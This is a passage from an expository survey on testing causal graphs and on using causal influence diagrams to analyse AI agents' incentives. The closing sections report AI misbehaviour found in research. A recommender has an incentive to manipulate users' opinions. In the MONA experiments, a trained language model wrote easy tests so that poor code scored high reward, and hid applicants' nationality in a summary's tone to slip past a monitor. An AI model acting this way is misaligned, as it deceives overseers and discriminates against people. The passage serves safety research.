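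Reporting the size of each dependence with a confidence interval would make weak tests easier to recognise, because a small sample gives a wide interval. Tuzcuoglu, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time*, did this for 33,374 operations and accepted partial correlations close to zero as negligible. But the threshold for negligible should depend on the effect under study. In their main six-month analysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in familiarity between surgeon and scrub nurse shortens an operation by only 0.019 to 0.031 standard deviations, so a violation that is tiny by ordinary conventions could be as large as the effect itself.

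### Why conditional independence is hard to test

Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no test can control false alarms in general and still detect conditional dependence, however large the sample. Their theorem concerns n independent observations of X, Y and Z from a distribution with a joint density. The null hypothesis contains every such distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z. If a test rejects with probability at most α under every distribution in the null, it also rejects with probability at most α under every such distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z.

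At the 5% level, such a test is no more useful than ignoring the data and rejecting one time in twenty at random. This holds for every sample size, even if all the variables lie within known bounds, but it requires Z to be continuous. If Z is the season, with two values, a researcher can test for independence within winter and within summer. Ordinary independence, with no Z, is also testable, because shuffling the values of Y shows what the data would look like if X and Y were unrelated.

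Shah and Peters' proof encodes one variable in the later digits of another. Suppose Z is a temperature of 18.3 degrees and X is 7 millimetres of rain. Changing the temperature to 18.3000007 barely alters the data, but X can now be read off from Z. Once Z is known, X gives no further information about Y, so X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. A test that usually rejects conditional independence on the original data will usually reject it on the altered data too, where rejecting is a mistake. The proof uses binary digits and adds a little noise so that the altered variables still have a density.

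Real variables are not normally encoded in the distant decimal places of other variables, so the natural response is to exclude distributions where this happens. Shah and Peters likewise conclude that a researcher has to choose a test whose assumptions suit the problem. They propose predicting X from Z and Y from Z with any suitable regression method, then testing whether the prediction errors are correlated. In large samples, this controls false alarms if the regressions are accurate enough, which mainly means that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. However, the test cannot detect a dependence that leaves the prediction errors uncorrelated.

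The choice of regression also matters for the applied studies. Let X = Z² + e and Y = Z² + e′, with independent errors and Z symmetric around zero. X and Y are independent given Z, but a straight-line regression on Z leaves Z² in both sets of residuals, so the partial correlation is positive even though the graph is right. The effects of age and weight may not be linear either, which could explain some of the weaker failures in the glucose study.

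### Better than random, or true

If the false-alarm rate of a test is unknown, it is hard to say how many failures are too many. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the graph with random relabellings of itself. Each relabelling keeps the pattern of arrows but shuffles the variable names, so "slip" might become a cause of "season". Each shuffled graph implies the same number of independencies, with conditioning sets of the same sizes, so the failure counts are comparable. The p-value is the proportion of shuffled graphs that fail no more tests than the original. The null hypothesis is that the graph is no better than a random labelling, so a small p-value favours the graph.

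The sprinkler graph has 120 relabellings. Only two imply the same independencies as the original graph. One is the original, and the other swaps sprinkler and rain, which leaves the arrows unchanged. With error-free tests and a faithful distribution, the p-value would be 2/120, or about 0.017. For a chain of three variables, two of the six relabellings are equivalent to the original, so the p-value cannot fall below a third. Eulig and colleagues check for this first and treat such a graph as unfalsifiable by their method.

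They applied the test to three graphs that experts or system records supplied:

| Data | Observations | Independencies that failed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 proteins in human immune cells | 853 cells | 8% | 0.03 |
| Six attributes of cars | 398 models | 50% | 0.00 |
| 39 services in a cloud application | 432 time periods | 22% | 0.00 |

All three graphs are significantly better than random at the 5% level, including one that fails half its tests. Eulig and colleagues concede that beating random graphs may seem a weak requirement, but partly wrong graphs often fail to meet it. When they simulated an expert who knew the arrows among 80% of the variables and guessed the rest, the resulting graphs were on average not significantly better than random on any of the three data sets.

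Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, test the null hypothesis that the graph is the true one, so here a small p-value counts against it. They use an event in which one variable's mechanism, the root cause, breaks down while the others work as usual. For every other variable, they calculate the probability of a value at least as extreme as the observed one, given its parents in the proposed graph. If the graph is correct and the variables are continuous, these probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and standard methods can combine them into a single p-value. If the graph is incorrect, some variable tends to have an extreme value even though none of its parents in the graph does. One outlier is enough if the researcher also has data from normal conditions and knows the root cause, or at least the maximum number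 of root causes.

This approach can distinguish some Markov equivalent graphs. Suppose the season is a continuous measure of dryness, and an exceptional drought leads people to run their sprinklers far more than usual. In the true graph, the drought explains the extreme sprinkler use. In the graph sprinkler → season → rain, the sprinkler has no parents, so nothing explains the extreme use, and the test can reject the graph.

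Orchard and colleagues applied their tests to a cloud application with known faults. The proposed graph was a map of which services call which, with the arrows reversed because a slow service delays those that depend on it. The graph performed better than random on the permutation test in every setting. The outlier tests rejected it more often than the significance level allows, and for almost every fault under heavy traffic. These results are compatible, since a graph can be much better than random and still be wrong. On light measurements from a laboratory device whose causal structure is well understood, the outlier tests did not reject the device's graph more often than expected.

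Some of the rejections may be false alarms. Probabilities conditional on many parents are difficult to estimate, so for the real data Orchard and colleagues used a simpler version of the test, which compares how extreme each variable is with how extreme its parents are. They proved that this version controls false alarms only if the true graph has at most one path between any two variables. This assumption is demanding for cloud software. The application that Eulig and colleagues studied, for example, has 40 arrows among 39 services, too many to satisfy it.

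### Graphs in medical journals

Many researchers never test their graphs. None of the 234 articles that Tennant and colleagues reviewed reported an attempt to check the graph against the data. In *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, Deng and Du (2026) examined 72 graphs from 66 studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. For 50 of the graphs, the researchers did not say what evidence supported the arrows, and only 11 graphs came with citations. This omission matters because independence tests often cannot determine an arrow's direction, so researchers need other evidence for it.

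A more basic problem is that researchers often do not follow the graph they have drawn. In 39 of the 72 cases, they did not adjust for the set of variables implied by the graph, usually determined by some form of the back-door criterion. For 19 of the 67 graphs that identified confounders, the researchers left some of them out of the analysis, in 15 cases because data were missing. In 23 cases they adjusted for extra variables, seven times for ones that were not in the graph. Deng and Du did not examine how much these mismatches changed the estimated effects.

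Only three of the 72 graphs depicted colliders. Deng and Du presumably mean common effects that a researcher might wrongly adjust for, since any graph with a confounder has at least one variable with two parents. Missing data and selective recruitment often create such variables. If a researcher leaves them out, the graph won't show that adjusting for one would produce a spurious association.

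## Analysing the incentives of AI agents

Every variable in the sprinkler graph has a fixed mechanism. If one variable is instead a decision that an AI system makes in pursuit of an objective, d-separation can show which information could improve that decision. Researchers can therefore study the system's incentives from a diagram of its task, without knowing how the system works inside.

### Causal influence diagrams

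A causal influence diagram is a causal DAG with three types of variable. An agent chooses the values of the decision variables, the utility variables measure how well it achieves its objective, and the remaining variables, called chance variables, behave as in any causal graph. An arrow from a variable into a decision is an information link, meaning the agent knows that variable's value when it decides. The probabilities for the decision come from the agent's policy, not from the diagram. A policy is a rule that assigns a choice to each possible set of observations, and an optimal policy maximises the expected total utility.

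Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to predict how machine learning systems will behave, assuming that training finds an optimal policy. Most of its results concern diagrams with a single decision.

### Useful and useless observations

Let D be the decision, X one of its observations, and U the utility variables that are descendants of D. X is useless if

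X ⊥ U | D and the other observations

where ⊥ stands for d-separation. Utility that the decision cannot affect is left out because it is the same whatever the agent chooses.

Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that predicts the university grades of applicants. Its arrows are:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade
- gender → predicted grade
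- predicted grade → accuracy

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. The system observes each applicant's gender and high school. In this hypothetical population, gender has no effect on grades, and race affects them only through the school.

To test gender, we condition on the predicted grade and the high school. Two paths lead from gender to accuracy:

- gender → predicted grade → accuracy. The predicted grade is the known middle of a chain, so it blocks the path.
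- gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy. The predicted grade is a known collider and lets dependence through, but the high school is the known middle of a fork and blocks the path.

Gender is therefore useless. To test whether the high school is useful, we condition on gender and the predicted grade. The path high school → education → grade → accuracy is active because the system observes neither education nor grade, so the high school may be useful.

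A real predictor might still use gender, for instance if the two happened to be correlated in a small training sample. The test shows only that an optimal policy does not need it.

Observations can also be useless because they are redundant. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The system observes the user's step count and a walking distance estimated from it. Both correlate with physical activity, which affects fitness, but once the system knows the step count, the distance estimate adds no information.

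The same test applies to variables the agent does not observe, provided they are not descendants of the decision. The analyst adds an information link from the variable to the decision and checks whether the new observation would be useless. If not, the diagram admits value of information for that variable, meaning that the agent might do better by observing it. Physical activity is an example, since the step count is an imperfect substitute for it.

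### How a predictor can respond to race

Some optimal policy always ignores the useless observations, so Everitt and colleagues delete the information links from those observations to the decision. They then ask which variables have a response incentive, meaning that every optimal policy would change its decision in response to some change in the variable. A diagram admits a response incentive on X exactly when a directed path from X to the decision remains after the deletion. In the grade-prediction example, the deletion removes the link from gender but leaves the path race → high school → predicted grade, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race even though the system never observes it.

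Suppose applicants come from two racial groups of equal size and attended one of two schools. Students from school A average 70 points at university, and students from school B average 60. In one group, 80% of applicants attended school A, and in the other, 30% did. A system that minimises squared error predicts 70 or 60 according to the school, so its average prediction is 68 for the first group and 63 for the second. For an applicant who would have attended the other school had their race been different, the prediction would also have differed by ten points.

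Kusner and colleagues (2017) define a decision as counterfactually unfair if changing a sensitive attribute, such as race, would change the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when there is a response incentive on that attribute.

Removing the high school from the inputs removes the only path from race to the prediction. The system's best policy is then to predict 65.5 for everyone, which is less accurate but does not respond to race. However, race now has value of information, which it did not have while the system knew the school. If someone later added race to the inputs, or a correlated variable such as postcode, the system could predict more accurately by giving 68 to one group and 63 to the other. A designer who removes the school therefore also has to check whether any other input is correlated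 with race.

The diagram shows the route by which race affects the decision, but not whether the original response to race was unfair. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) note in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that some critics of counterfactual fairness accept an effect of race when it passes through a reasonable basis for the decision.

### Why completeness needed its own proof

The observation test is sound because d-separation is sound. If X is independent of the downstream utility given the decision and the other observations, knowing X cannot change the expected utility of any choice.

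Completeness means that whenever the test fails to rule out X, at least one model with the same diagram makes X valuable. The completeness of d-separation is not enough to prove this. It guarantees a model in which X and the utility are dependent, but X is valuable only if knowing it can lead to a better decision. Suppose both schools have the same average grade, but grades at one are more spread out. Knowing the school then helps to predict the size of the error, so school and accuracy are dependent. But the best prediction is the same for both schools, so knowing the school does not improve it. Everitt and colleagues found this gap in Nielsen and Jensen's 1999 attempt at a proof.

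The proof builds a model in which the observation is valuable. In one simple case, the agent sees the first of two fair coins, learns whether the two match, and has to guess the second. It gains a point if it is right and loses one if it is wrong. Neither observation helps alone, but together they determine the answer, so seeing the first coin raises the expected score from 0 to 1. The coins are d-connected given what the agent has observed, because the match is a collider between them. Someone who looked only at correlations would discard the first coin, because it is independent of the second.

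As with d-separation, completeness shows only what is possible. In a particular population, knowing the school might improve predictions greatly or not at all. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria cannot compare the strength of different incentives, which would require numerical information as well as the graph.

### Incentives to control

A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by setting it in addition to making its usual decision. A diagram admits value of control for a variable exactly when a directed path from the variable to the utility remains after deleting useless links. Gender does not meet this condition, because its only directed path to accuracy runs through the useless link to the predicted grade. Race does, because it affects accuracy through the school, although a grade predictor cannot change anyone's race.

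Everitt and colleagues therefore define an instrumental control incentive, which also requires that the decision can affect the variable. Suppose X responded as if the agent had made a different decision, while everything else that affects utility still responded to the actual one. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if this would change the expected utility under every optimal policy. The graphical test is whether a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility, since the decision must be able to change X and X must be able to affect the utility. The test doesn't involve d-separation, because it concerns only the effects of the decision.

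| Concept | Question about X | Graphical test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Could observing X improve the decision? | With a link from X to the decision, X is d-connected to downstream utility given the decision and the other observations |
| Response incentive | Could every optimal policy respond to X? | Directed path from X to the decision, after deleting useless links |
| Value of control | Could the agent gain by setting X? | Directed path from X to utility, after deleting useless links |
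| Instrumental control incentive | Could the agent gain by influencing X through its decision? | Directed path from the decision through X to utility |

The example for control incentives is a system that chooses posts for a social media user and receives a reward for clicks. It observes a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks directly and also influence the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The path posts → influenced opinions → clicks therefore admits an incentive to influence opinions. For example, the system might show posts that provoke strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict.

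Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead. A separately trained model predicts the clicks from the posts and the model of the user's original opinions. The posts can still change the user's opinions as a side effect, but those changes no longer affect the reward, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

The solution also depends on how the click predictor is trained. Ordinary click records include the effect of earlier posts on users' opinions, so a predictor trained on them could pass that effect back into the reward. Carey and colleagues suggest training the predictor on data in which each user sees only one post. They also warn that removing an incentive to control one variable achieves little if controlling another leads to the same decisions.

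### Several decisions and agents

When a diagram contains several decisions, the best policy for one may depend on the policy for another. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, call this strategic relevance and test for it with the dummy parent that Geiger and colleagues used for probability tables. To check whether the policy for decision B matters to decision A, they give B a dummy parent that represents its policy, then condition on A and its observations. If the dummy parent is d-connected to a utility that A can affect, B's policy may matter to A.

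In their example, Alice wants a sea view and considers poisoning her neighbour Bob's tree. Bob can see whether the tree is sick, but not whether Alice poisoned it, and can pay for a tree doctor. Alice's best choice depends on Bob's policy, because the doctor affects whether the tree dies. Bob's best choice doesn't depend on Alice's policy, because once he knows the tree is sick, the cause doesn't affect its chances of survival. In the graph, his observation blocks the path from her policy to his utility. An analyst can therefore solve for Bob's policy first and use it to find Alice's. Large games often split into smaller ones like this, which can make them exponentially faster to solve.

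An agent's policy can still matter to another agent that observes its decision. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a job market in which a worker knows whether they are hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only whether the worker has a degree. It gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. If only hard workers go to university, the firm should hire every graduate. If everyone goes, a degree carries no information, and the firm should hire graduates only if more than a third of workers are hard-working.

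In the diagram, the worker's temperament and the dummy parent for the worker's policy both point to the university decision, which makes that decision a collider. The firm observes the decision, so the path from the policy through temperament to the firm's payoff is active. If the firm could also observe temperament, observing it would block the path, and the worker's policy would no longer matter.

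Hammond and colleagues extend the test to all the variables in a game by giving each one a mechanism variable, which represents its policy or probability table. The extended diagram distinguishes interventions that agents know about from ones they don't. For example, if a government made university compulsory after the firm had fixed its hiring policy, lazy graduates would get the same job offers as hard-working ones. If the firm knew beforehand, it would stop treating a degree as evidence of hard work.

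### Finding the right diagram

All these results assume that the diagram is correct, including which variables are decisions and what each agent is optimising. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to check this by experiment. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

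Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the ice makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, it should change its policy. It should also change its policy if the ice makes it slip more than half the time. To distinguish the goal from a means to it, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it values its position only as a way of reaching the cheese.

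The dummy-parent test predicts the results of such experiments from a diagram. If a dummy parent of the mouse's position is d-connected to the cheese reward given the mouse's choice, changing how the mouse slips should be able to change its policy. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents always act optimally and that the experimenter can change every mechanism in a way the agents can respond to. These conditions are hard to meet for a deployed AI system, although the experiments are easier in software simulations. A trained policy that no longer learns would not adapt to the changes, so Kenton and colleagues usually treat the training process as the agent.

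Actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, show how much a modelling mistake can matter. The critic estimates the reward for each action, and the actor uses these estimates to choose what to do. One plausible diagram treats only the critic as an agent, with accurate estimates as its objective. Applying the control criterion to this diagram suggests that the system has no incentive to influence its environment, although the actor and critic together are trained to do so.

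Kenton and colleagues also criticise the diagram for predicted clicks. If the predictor learns from past user data, a change in how posts influence people changes what the predictor rewards, and the recommender's policy adapts. The original diagram looks the same whether or not this happens. They conclude that the incentive criteria are reliable only if the mechanisms of the non-decision variables do not depend on other mechanisms. Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a case that meets this condition, but the diagram alone does not establish that it does.

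*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* can find an agent in a model with explicit mechanism variables but no agent in essentially the same model without them. It proposes a continuous measure that avoids this problem.

More recent work tries to automate drawing diagrams. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm for adding utility variables to a causal graph, but someone still has to supply the graph and identify which variables contribute value. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent draws a causal influence diagram of its task, uses it to choose actions and revises it as it learns more. The diagram can help people check the agent's reasoning, but it is only as accurate as the model's understanding of the task.

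### Tests on trained systems

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied the instrumental control criterion to a training method and then tested the method on trained systems. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for its later consequences, so an agent can have an incentive to set up a later opportunity to cheat. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states and rewards, while an ordinary agent does.

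The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two tasks with two steps each. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It learned under ordinary training to write tests that were correct but too easy, which earned high rewards for poor code. It received lower rewards with MONA but wrote code that did better on separate, more thorough tests.

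The other task resembles the grade-prediction example. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow agreed with it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, without alerting a monitor that looked for references to nationality. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

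In a further experiment on the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of a fixed copy of a model finishing the task, and the cheating returned. This fits the theory, because the approval now depended on the fixed model's decision, which the summary could influence. It also shows that training on one step at a time is not enough to prevent the cheating if the approval depends on outcomes.

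These results support the control criterion in tasks that the researchers designed so that cheating would increase the reward. They do not test the criteria based on d-separation, because nobody used the diagram to predict which observations a trained model would ignore. MONA also leaves an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, and it does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.
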